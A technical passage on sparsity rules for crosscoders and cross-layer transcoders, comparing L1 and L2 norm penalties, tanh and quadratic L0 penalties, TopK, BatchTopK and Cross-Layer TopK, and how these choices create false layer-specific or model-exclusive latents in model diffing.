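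Raising the coefficient gradually softens this effect. Anthropic starts $\lambda$ at zero and increases it linearly over the first 5% of training, and *Crosscoding Through Time* does the same up to a final value of 2. The starting norm still matters during this period because it determines the size of the first reconstructions. Anthropic found that the initial error of its SAEs rose with the number of latents and thought this might cause trouble in very large dictionaries. If a crosscoder starts with equal decoder norms at every layer, a latent can become layer-specific only if its decoder vectors at the other layers shrink during training.

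## Other ways to enforce sparsity

Both norm penalties grow in proportion to a latent's activation, so they shrink strong activations as well as removing weak ones. Designers can avoid this by limiting the number of active latents more directly, either with a penalty that stops growing once a latent is clearly active or with a rule that keeps a fixed number of latents active and needs no sparsity penalty.

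### Shrinkage

Let $t$ be a feature's strength on some token, and let $v$ be its latent's contribution, the activation times the decoder norm. Under L1, $v$ ends up $\lambda/2$ below $t$, or at zero if $t$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. This is the same shrinkage that affected the decoder norms in the earlier simplified case. Other latents can supply the missing part, but that raises L0. Raising $\lambda$ to remove more of the weak activations also shrinks the strong ones further.

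TopK enforces sparsity without shrinking the activations it keeps. It computes every latent's pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss doesn't penalize the size of an activation, so training minimizes $(t-v)^2$ for each latent kept, which gives $v=t$. JumpReLU can also avoid shrinkage if the penalty depends only on whether a latent is active, because activations above the threshold pass through unchanged.

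Methods that reduce shrinkage tend to produce more dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. In a comparison by Anthropic, an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13 latents active on more than 1% of tokens. A TopK SAE with $k=50$ had 261, and one with $k=20$ had 54. With $k=100$, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these had no clear meaning. At lower values of $k$, the dense latents seemed harmless. Anthropic's researchers scored 100 latents without knowing which method had produced them, and found no discernible difference in quality.

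### A penalty that levels off

In February 2024, Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty on each activation with $(A/B)\tanh(Bv)$. Near zero, this has the same slope as an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$, but it flattens as $v$ grows, so it doesn't push strong activations down. The resulting SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and downstream loss, but they also had latents active on more than 10% of tokens and were much harder to interpret. No choice of $A$ and $B$ solved this, and Anthropic set the idea aside. It later softened this judgment after seeing that TopK also produced dense latents without obvious harm at low L0.

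By January 2025, Anthropic had combined the tanh penalty with JumpReLU, and Ameisen and colleagues used this combination for their CLTs. With $R_i^\ell$ for the joint decoder norm of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,z_i^\ell R_i^\ell\big)$$

At Anthropic's suggested value of $c=4$, a latent that contributes 0.25 adds $0.76\lambda$ to the loss, one that contributes 1 adds $0.999\lambda$, and one that contributes 10 adds $\lambda$. When active latents each contribute more than about 1, which is small for activation vectors of length $\sqrt n$, the penalty is approximately $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, regardless of how many layers each one writes to.

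This makes the coefficient easier to interpret than under L1. Anthropic suggests values of 10 to 20 for its SAEs, so a clearly active latent has to lower the squared error by about that much to offset its penalty. For $n=4{,}096$, a reduction of 20 is about 0.5% of the squared length of a typical activation vector.

The jump in JumpReLU complicates training, because a small change in the threshold usually changes nothing and so has no gradient. Designers use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope whenever a pre-activation falls within a window around the threshold. The width of the window, called the bandwidth, is one more setting to choose. A latent that stays far below its threshold on every token still gets no signal and remains dead. Anthropic therefore adds a pre-activation loss, here for a single layer:

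$$\lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the threshold of latent $i$. The coefficient, $3\times10^{-6}$, can be tiny because the term applies to nearly every latent on every token. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which trains CLTs on vision transformers, keeps the tanh penalty but replaces this term with the negative sum of all pre-activations. As written, that version pushes up active latents too.

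The tanh penalty controls the trade-off between error and sparsity but doesn't set L0 directly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the penalty coefficient for larger CLTs because L0 otherwise grew with dictionary size. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 collaboration between several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the coefficient, $c$ and the learning rate interact, and that a poor combination leaves many latents dead. They add that the pre-activation loss can look more effective than it is because it can keep useless latents alive.

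Anthropic's version of JumpReLU may be easier to train than the original, which penalizes L0 directly. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, SAEs trained the original way needed about 2 billion tokens, and L0 hardly responded to the sparsity coefficient for roughly the first billion. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient much as it does with an L1 penalty.

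### A penalty around a target

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalize the distance between L0 and a chosen target $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|z\|_0-L^\star\big)^2$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents, and a straight-through estimator again supplies the gradient. The slope of the penalty with respect to L0 is $4\lambda(L_0-L^\star)/L^\star$. The slope is zero at the target $L^\star$, rises to $\lambda$ at 1.25 times the target, which matches the constant slope of an ordinary L0 penalty, and reaches $4\lambda$ at twice the target. Below the target it is negative, so the penalty pushes L0 up.

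McDougall and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 50,000 training steps. For crosscoders and CLTs, they also lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps, from the combined L0 of the latents they had copied from single-layer dictionaries to a final value of 50 or 150 in the released versions. A second penalty acts on latents that are active too often. In single-layer SAEs, an aggressive version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

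The typical failure is that L0 stops falling before it reaches the target. Suppose one more active latent would lower the squared error by $g$. Training settles where this gain equals the slope of the penalty, which gives

$$\frac{L_0-L^\star}{L^\star}=\frac{g}{4\lambda}$$

Since an extra latent nearly always helps the reconstruction, $g$ is positive and L0 ends above the target. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with a target of 360 and $\lambda=5$, and it ended with 452 active latents, 26% above the target. By the formula, halving the overshoot would require roughly doubling $\lambda$. But they found that many latents die if L0 falls too fast, so they had to tune $\lambda$ over repeated training runs.

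### Keeping a fixed number of latents

The simplest TopK rule for a CLT or a set of PLTs applies the selection separately at each layer:

$$z^\ell=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x_\ell+b^\ell_{\text{enc}},\;k\big)$$

If each of $L$ layers keeps only its top $k$ latents, the global L0 is $Lk$ and there is no sparsity coefficient to tune. The main risk is dead latents, since a latent that never ranks among the top $k$ gets no gradient. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, typically with a weight of 1/32, that trains latents that have been inactive for some time to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

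It is unclear whether this gives a better CLT than JumpReLU with a tanh penalty. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got their best CLTs with JumpReLU but considered TopK a solid alternative that needs less tuning. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on two image patch sizes and three datasets, with $k=128$ for TopK. With the larger patches, TopK explained more variance on all three datasets, for example 91.0% against 88.9% on CIFAR-100. With the smaller patches, JumpReLU explained more on two datasets and tied on the third. The paper's table gives no L0 for the JumpReLU versions, so either method may have had more active latents.

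A fixed $k$ also gives every token the same number of active latents, however difficult the token is. BatchTopK, introduced for SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), fixes only the average number. It keeps the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a difficult token can use more latents than an easy one. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came mostly from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

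With 16, 32 and 64 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both models, but on Gemma 2 2B it beat JumpReLU on downstream loss only at 16 latents.

The selection depends on which other tokens are in the batch, which is impractical once the dictionary is in use. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a threshold:

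$$\theta=\mathbb E_{\text{batches}}\Big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij}>0\}\Big]$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$. The whole SAE uses a single threshold, which is the smallest activation selected in each batch, averaged over many batches. If the threshold is too high or too low, L0 at inference will differ from L0 in training.

### One budget for all layers

Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, just as some tokens are. The vision CLTs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained with TopK explained at least 96% of the variance at the first and last of 12 layers, but only about 86% in the worst of the later middle layers. A penalty summed over layers lets training place active latents in the layers where they reduce the error most, which a rule that gives every layer the same $k$ does not allow.

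*Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November 2026, also lets the number of active latents vary across layers, but uses TopK. For each token, it pools the latents of all layers and keeps the $K=Lk$ with the highest scores, defined as the rectified pre-activation times the joint decoder norm. The selected latents keep their ordinary activations. Global L0 is therefore the same for every token, and no threshold is needed afterwards. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already tried such a "global" TopK, and their early results were about as good as with per-layer TopK.

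Zhuo and colleagues compared it with three other ways of training their 36-layer CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained every version on 3.2 billion tokens. The TopK versions started with a budget of 3,600 latents per token, which fell linearly to 360 over the first quarter of training. The last two columns give scores for the attribution graphs of 100 prompts. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that passes only through latents, and completeness is the average share of each node's input that does not come from reconstruction error.

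| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK over all layers, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| BatchTopK over all layers, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

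Cross-Layer TopK and TopK per layer give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they select active latents. Sharing the budget across layers lowered FVU by 0.57 percentage points. In separate runs with budgets $K$ from 180 to 720 latents, Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU scales as $K^{-0.13}$, so TopK per layer would need about 17% more active latents to match the shared budget. Sharing the budget also raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. These gains are modest, and the paper's table of scores gives no error bars.

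Cross-Layer TopK improved some layers at the expense of others, which the average does not show. TopK per layer used 10 latents in every layer, while Cross-Layer TopK used 12 to 14 in most layers from 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16, and only 0.90 at layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with its FVU under TopK per layer. FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, which were the hardest to reconstruct. It improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, by as much as 2.2 points at layer 35. A researcher who mainly studies the last layers might therefore prefer TopK per layer.

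The shift only partly follows reconstruction difficulty. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents even though it is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to the fact that early latents can write to every later layer with little added overhead. The JumpReLU version also peaked at layer 16, but its allocation was much more uneven, ranging from 1.35 to 28.49 latents.

### The gap in BatchTopK

During training, BatchTopK had a slightly lower FVU than Cross-Layer TopK. Once thresholds replaced the batch selection, its FVU rose by about two points and its L0 fell from 360 to 289. By the same scaling rule, the drop in L0 accounts for only about 0.8 points of the rise. The rest probably reflects poor selection of activations, though some may come from measuring the first FVU on training text and the second on held-out text.

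Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gap to how they fitted the thresholds. For each latent, they took the smallest surviving activation in every batch where the latent was active, then averaged these values. Suppose a latent's surviving activations are spread evenly between 1 and 3. If 99 survive in each batch, the smallest averages about 1.02, close to the true cut-off of 1. If only one survives in each batch, the average is 2, so the threshold for such a rare latent would remove half of the activations that training had kept.

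Bussmann and colleagues avoid most of this bias because the minimum over all latents in a large batch lies very close to the cut-off. The result for Qwen3 is therefore a reason not to fit a threshold for each latent in this way, but it isn't evidence of how BatchTopK would perform in a CLT with a single threshold on the score.

### The JumpReLU baseline and the speed-up

JumpReLU had the highest FVU in the study despite using the most latents. At 452 latents, the scaling rule predicts an FVU of about 26.3% for Cross-Layer TopK, nearly six points lower. Part of this gap comes from dead latents, which left JumpReLU with a dictionary only 59% of its nominal size. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU scales as dictionary size to the power $-0.16$, so a 41% smaller dictionary should raise the predicted FVU to about 28.6%. This rough estimate suggests that dead latents explain somewhat less than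 half of the gap.

However, this was only one JumpReLU recipe. It combined the quadratic penalty of Gemma Scope 2 with Anthropic's pre-activation loss, and it did not use the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used to train their CLTs. It also started from random weights with a constant target of 360, whereas McDougall and colleagues started from trained dictionaries and lowered the target gradually. Its starting thresholds were about 0.03, compared with 1.1 in Anthropic's recipe. The baseline missed its target and lost 41% of its latents, so it probably doesn't show JumpReLU at its best, especially since JumpReLU did best among the CLTs on GPT-2. The higher L0 also makes the graph scores harder to interpret. JumpReLU came second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the extra latents through which influence can pass.

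The study also includes only CLTs, with no PLT baseline, so it can show which selection rule suits a CLT but not whether a CLT is better than 36 separate transcoders.

A fixed number of active latents also makes training faster. Usually, each GPU holds some of the latents and computes their part of the reconstruction for every layer, and the GPUs then sum their results. On 128 GPUs, a training step took 1.025 seconds this way. Zhuo and colleagues instead exchanged only the 360 active latents of each token and had each GPU compute one slice of the output. That alone cut the step to 0.552 seconds, even though each GPU still multiplied by its full slice of the decoder matrices. Reading only the decoder vectors of active latents reduced it to 0.355 seconds, 2.9 times faster than the usual method. They timed this with the final number of active latents, so the saving should be smaller early in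 training, when up to ten times as many are active.

JumpReLU can use sparse decoding too, so the factor of 2.9 is not an advantage over a well-engineered JumpReLU CLT. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), a software library for training CLTs, measures L0 on every batch and switches to sparse decoding once L0 is low enough. For a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, L0 fell below 100 within the first third of training. A fixed budget removes the need to monitor L0 or to handle a number of active latents that varies by token.

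### Penalizing interactions between latents

Even with few active latents, a language model's next step can be hard to explain if many of them affect the same neuron. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, adds a penalty for this on top of BatchTopK. For each MLP neuron and token, it finds the latent with the largest effect on the neuron's input and penalizes the average effect of all the others:

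$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{k,\ell,x}\,\mathbb E_{j\ne i}\,\Big|\,z_j\,\big(W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\,d_j^{\,\ell-1}\big)_k\Big|$$

Here $k$ is the neuron, $x$ the token, $i$ the dominant latent and $W_{\text{in}}^\ell$ the MLP's input matrix. The experiments used an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 latents, about 20 of them active per token, on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the dominant latent accounted for 30% of the summed absolute effects on a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, or to 92% with a 25% increase.

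The paper then tested the model's second layer by keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron. At a moderate penalty, the dominant latents alone retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A penalty five times as strong halved the full reconstruction's performance at that layer, but even then automated interpretability scores hardly changed.

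These results come mainly from a small model whose neurons are unusually easy to interpret, and the penalty applies only to interactions in MLPs. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction loss looked similar in the larger Pythia models, but it is still unknown whether single latents would account for as much of the computation in a frontier model.

### Choosing a method

For a CLT with a fixed global L0, one shared TopK budget needs the least tuning. JumpReLU is worth the extra work if the number of active latents should vary between tokens, or if the designer wants to penalize dense latents directly. BatchTopK also allows the number to vary, and is suitable if L0 and FVU remain acceptable on new text after the threshold replaces the batch selection.

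| Method | What it fixes | What to tune | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh penalty with JumpReLU | Roughly how much error an active latent must remove | $\lambda$, $c$, bandwidth, learning rate, pre-activation loss | L0 as the dictionary grows, dead and dense latents |
| Quadratic L0 penalty with JumpReLU | A target for L0, often overshot | $\lambda$ and its warm-up, bandwidth, schedule of the target | Final L0 against the target, dead latents |
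| TopK per layer | L0 at every layer, for every token | $k$, auxiliary loss | FVU of the hardest layers, dead and dense latents |
| BatchTopK | Average L0 in training | $k$, auxiliary loss, how to fit the threshold | L0 and FVU on new text with the threshold in place |
| One TopK budget for all layers | Global L0 for every token | $K$ and its warm-up, auxiliary loss | Latents and FVU at each layer, especially the last ones |
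| Interaction penalty, added to another method | Nothing exactly; it concentrates each neuron's input on one latent | Strength of the penalty | Reconstruction loss, performance with all latents kept |

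## How the penalty decides which latents span layers

One latent that writes to $k$ layers can give the same reconstruction as $k$ latents that write to one layer each, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity rule. If the rule favors neither, the choice depends on the size of the dictionary and on small differences in when a feature appears at each layer.

### The cost of writing to more layers

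The table compares the two descriptions for a feature that always appears at all $k$ layers together, with the product of activation and decoder norm equal to 1 at each layer.

| Sparsity rule | One latent on $k$ layers | $k$ latents on one layer each | Ratio | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-of-norms | $k$ | $k$ | 1 | 16 against 16 |
| L2-of-norms | $\sqrt k$ | $k$ | $1/\sqrt k$ | 4 against 16 |
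| Tanh of the joint norm, saturated | about 1 | about $k$ | about $1/k$ | 1 against 16 |
| TopK or BatchTopK, one shared budget | 1 slot | $k$ slots | $1/k$ | 1 against 16 |
| TopK, a separate budget for each layer written to | $k$ slots | $k$ slots | 1 | 16 against 16 |

The tanh row holds only for latents that are clearly active. With $c=4$ and a contribution of just 0.05 at each of 16 layers, the wide latent adds 0.66 to the penalty and the 16 narrow ones add 3.16 together. The ratio is 0.21, close to the 0.25 that L2-of-norms gives. As the feature gets stronger, the ratio therefore falls from about $1/\sqrt k$ to $1/k$.

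Under TopK, a wide latent also has a better chance of selection. With the joint-norm score that Zhuo and colleagues use, the wide latent scores 4 and each narrow latent scores 1. With the summed norms that Minder and colleagues use, the wide latent scores 16. Each extra layer adds to a latent's summed norm, which raises its penalty under L1 but improves its chance of selection under TopK.

### When the penalty is neutral

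Merging latents across layers doesn't reduce the L1-of-norms penalty, but it is still worthwhile when the dictionary is small. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Anthropic, explains why for crosscoders that compare two models. A latent that writes to both models incurs twice the penalty of a latent that writes to one, but it also removes twice as much error. If the error it removes exceeds the penalty by $g$ in each model, the shared latent lowers the loss by $2g$ while taking up one place in the dictionary. By the same reasoning, a latent on 16 layers lowers the loss by $16g$.

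A narrow latent has to make up for this, usually by being active more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model. With 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, this difference disappeared. In comparisons of real Claude models, exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. If the same holds for layers, some layer-specific latents in a small dictionary will be mixtures of several features.

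Differences in activation pattern pull the other way, as in the earlier example of a concept that is usually, but not always, active in both models. To put numbers on this for two layers, suppose a feature has strength 1 wherever it appears. Out of 100 tokens, it appears at both of two layers on 80, at only the first layer on 10, and at only the second on 10. Ignoring shrinkage, three descriptions compare as follows, with all quantities summed over the 100 tokens:

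| Latents | Squared error | L1-of-norms | L2-of-norms | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, writing to both layers on every token | 18 | 180 | 127 | 100 |
| Two, one for each layer | 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Three: both layers, first only, second only | 0 | 180 | 133 | 100 |

The single latent does best with a decoder norm of 0.9 at each layer, which is slightly too weak where the feature is present and wrong where it is absent. The L1-of-norms penalty is the same for all three descriptions, so a small dictionary does better with the pair than with the three latents. Each latent in the pair then appears to belong to a single layer, although the feature is usually present at both layers.

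TopK discourages that pair because it needs 180 activations instead of 100. Training favors three latents, or just one if the dictionary has little room. The single latent looks shared, but on 20 of the 100 tokens it writes to a layer where the feature is absent. TopK therefore makes false layer-specific latents less likely and false multi-layer latents more likely.

### False exclusives in two-model crosscoders

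The most detailed evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. They trained one crosscoder with L1-of-norms and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, and they tuned both to have about 100 active per token. They then sorted latents by the relative size of their two decoder norms:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

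A latent counts as chat-only if $\Delta_j\ge 0.9$, so its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5.

A latent can look chat-only even when the base model also has the feature, and this can happen in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the latent's base decoder vector shrinks to zero, which leaves the feature's contribution in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, as in the two-latent description above.

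Minder and colleagues test for both with a method called latent scaling. They take the latent's chat decoder vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta\,z_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This least-squares problem has a closed-form solution. The same fit on the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. If features are either on or off, $\beta$ is the feature's strength times the probability that it is present when the latent is active. In the 100-token example, the latent for the first layer is active on 90 tokens, and the feature is present at the second layer on 80 of those. The latent's ratio is therefore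 about 0.89, so it isn't layer-specific.

The method tells the two problems apart by replacing the activations with other targets. Fitting what the other latents leave unexplained gives an error ratio, which is high under complete shrinkage. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction gives a reconstruction ratio, which is high under latent decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of many chat-only latents overlapped with those of shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two groups' reconstruction ratios did not overlap, and the error ratios were almost zero.

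Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, counting an exclusive latent as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive to the tuned model, L1 | False | Exclusive to the tuned model, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
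| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

They also searched directly for matching latents and found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models may represent some concepts identically but use them on different inputs. In the remaining pairs, the latents' activations overlapped more, as decoupling predicts. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

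Minder and colleagues also tested whether the norms identify latents that matter for behavior. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the unmodified chat model's. Using all latents reduced this gap by 78% over the first nine response tokens they scored, for both crosscoders. They then split the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder into a higher and a lower half. For BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the gap by 50% and the lower half by 6%. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling did identify the important ones. So the L1 crosscoder had learned about as much of the difference between the models, but its decoder norms were a poor indicator of which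 latents represented it.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variance on held-out text, compared with about 84% for the L1 crosscoder, and its decoder vectors started at a norm of 1.0 rather than 0.05. These differences could explain some of the gap in false exclusives. But the pattern recurred on every pair of models, and it matches what one would expect from the two objectives. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later method for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, uses BatchTopK for this reason.

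BatchTopK has the opposite weakness. It labels very few latents as exclusive, though most of those are genuine. In the Gemma crosscoder, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the 134 that passed the norm threshold. After medical tuning, no latent passed the threshold, yet 55 had ratios below 0.4. Minder and colleagues trace this to a bias in the selection rule towards shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so the rule selects it over an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model.

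They tried to remove the bias by giving each model its own budget, as in the last row of the cost table. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the scaling test did not increase. Ranking by joint norm instead of summed norms didn't help either. So a neutral rule led to the same kind of error in TopK as in L1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found the same tendency toward shared latents when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. In a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, decoder norms were almost never exactly zero. Even among the 500 latents most biased toward Llama, the Qwen decoder vector accounted for an average of 11% of the two decoders' summed norm.

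### From two models to many layers

The crosscoder's equations are the same for models and layers, so both problems can also occur across layers. Complete shrinkage is a greater risk with many layers, because a feature spread thinly over 16 of them can fall below the L1-of-norms threshold at every one. Decoupling can split a latent shared by two models in only one way, but it can split a latent on 16 consecutive layers into consecutive blocks in 32,767 ways, all with the same L1-of-norms penalty. TopK's bias also grows with the number of layers. A latent that lowers the loss by 0.1 at each of 16 layers lowers it by 1.6 in total, so it ranks above one that lowers it by 1.0 at a single layer.

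Unlike two separate models, neighboring layers are connected by the residual stream, which carries most of layer 5 into layer 6. A feature's activation pattern should therefore be almost the same at both layers and diverge gradually as layers get farther apart. Under L1-of-norms, decoupling would then be more likely to split a feature that persists across many layers into a few latents, each spanning several layers, than into one latent per layer.

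The categories are also less clear when latents change gradually across layers. Many latents in the 18-layer crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues fade slowly on either side of a peak, so the cut-off determines how many count as layer-specific. They did find three distinct groups within a single model, using a crosscoder that read a layer's residual stream before the MLP and rebuilt both that stream and the MLP's output. It had latents for the input only, for the output only, and for both. They interpret the output-only group as newly computed features. That may well be right, but the clean separation alone doesn't establish it, because they trained with L1-of-norms, which also produced three clear groups in the Gemma comparison, where most of the chat-only group was false.

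Latent scaling needs a change before it can work across layers. It looks for the chat model's decoder direction in the base model, which is reasonable because fine-tuning mostly preserves directions. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors. Directions drift much more between layers, so a low ratio could mean that the feature has rotated, not that it is absent. One solution is to fit a free vector at the other layer instead of a multiple of a known one. The best fit to a target $y$ is

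$$v=\frac{\mathbb E[z_j\,y]}{\mathbb E[z_j^2]}$$

However, a free vector also captures any other feature that tends to be active at the same time, so the test needs a baseline, such as the fit for latents from unrelated contexts.

The recommendation to use BatchTopK applies least well across layers, because it addresses latents that falsely appear exclusive, while the more common problem there may be latents that falsely appear wide. Demou and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on eight layers and found that decoder norms were spread almost evenly over all eight, although each latent's activation depended on only about two. They treat this as a different failure from the one in two-model crosscoders. In CLTs, the joint-norm tanh penalty and a shared TopK budget also favor wide latents, which can in turn favor latents that read from early layers.

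### Layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B

Direct tests of the penalty on two layers of one model are rare. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, includes one in an appendix. It trains crosscoders with 8,192 latents on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers, using about three million tokens. A latent counts as exclusive to a layer if that layer has more than 90% of the summed decoder norm. One set of runs used L1-of-norms, with these results:

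| Coefficient | Active latents per token | Exclusive to layer 12 | Exclusive to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,707.5 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| 0.003 | 619.5 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| 0.010 | 62.9 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

L2-of-norms produced no exclusive latents at any of the three coefficients, and TopK produced none either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise remark that computing the decoder norm over both models together does not result in exclusive latents. L2-of-norms left more latents active than L1-of-norms at the same coefficient, for example 104.1 against 62.9 at 0.010. This difference in sparsity can't explain the lack of exclusive latents, since L1-of-norms produced some at both higher and lower sparsity.

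The share of exclusive latents under L1-of-norms fell from 28% to about 1% as the coefficient rose tenfold, even though a stronger penalty should set more of a fixed latent's decoder norms to zero. This may be because a strong penalty also eliminates whole latents, and those that reduce error at only one layer are the easiest to lose. The 28% is of little practical interest because it comes from a dictionary with more active latents than the activations have dimensions (2,048). At a more useful sparsity, at most about 90 of the 8,192 latents were exclusive.

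Nearly all of those belonged to layer 16. This makes sense if features at layer 12 mostly persist while the layers in between add new ones. But the paper measures decoder norms in the original activation units, so larger activations at layer 16 would also push more latents past the 90% threshold for that layer. These figures come from one training run per coefficient, so small differences between them mean little.

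In control experiments, the crosscoder's two inputs were identical copies of layer 12, so no latent should have been exclusive to one input. Neither norm penalty produced any exclusive latents. Under L1-of-norms, splitting a shared latent into two exclusive ones would have added no penalty, so something else must have favored merging, and limited dictionary size is the obvious candidate. The result also suggests that the decoupling in Gemma depends on real differences between the two sets of activations.

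The other control doubles the second copy's coefficient along the first principal component, so the two inputs differ in strength but not in content. In the middle layers of this model, that single direction carries well over 90% of the variance because of a few extremely large values, known as massive activations. A latent aligned with it should then have a decoder vector twice as long for the second copy as for the first. That gives the second copy 67% of the summed norm, well short of the 90% threshold for exclusivity. Again, neither penalty produced exclusive latents, so a twofold difference in strength was not enough to make a latent look exclusive.

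The dominant component also makes the latents that most reduce the reconstruction error vary between training runs. The paper ranked latents by how much each one reduced this error and checked whether the top 50 reappeared in crosscoders trained from other random starting weights. For layers 12 and 16, only 2.7% of the top 50 reappeared, although 72.7% of all latents had a match. Many different sets of latents can add up to the same dominant direction, and each training run ends up with a different one of these sets. When the paper removed the dominant component from both layers before the crosscoder reconstructed them, the share of matching top latents rose to 93.0%. The share was only 3.3% when the paper instead removed a random direction or scaled the two outputs separately.

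Since one direction dominates much of the model's depth, latents that help reconstruct it probably write to many layers. A list of the most important wide latents could therefore consist mostly of latents that arose by chance in one training run. Training a second crosscoder from different starting weights would show whether they recur.

### Assigning span in advance

Designers can also decide which latents are shared before training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this to make exclusive latents easier to interpret. They reserved a set $S$ of latents for shared features, gave each a single decoder vector for both models, and reduced the penalty on them. The remaining latents, $F$, kept separate decoder vectors and the usual L1-of-norms penalty:

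$$\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,\|d_i\|_2+\lambda_F\sum_{i\in F} z_i\big(\|d_i^{A}\|_2+\|d_i^{B}\|_2\big),\qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F}\approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

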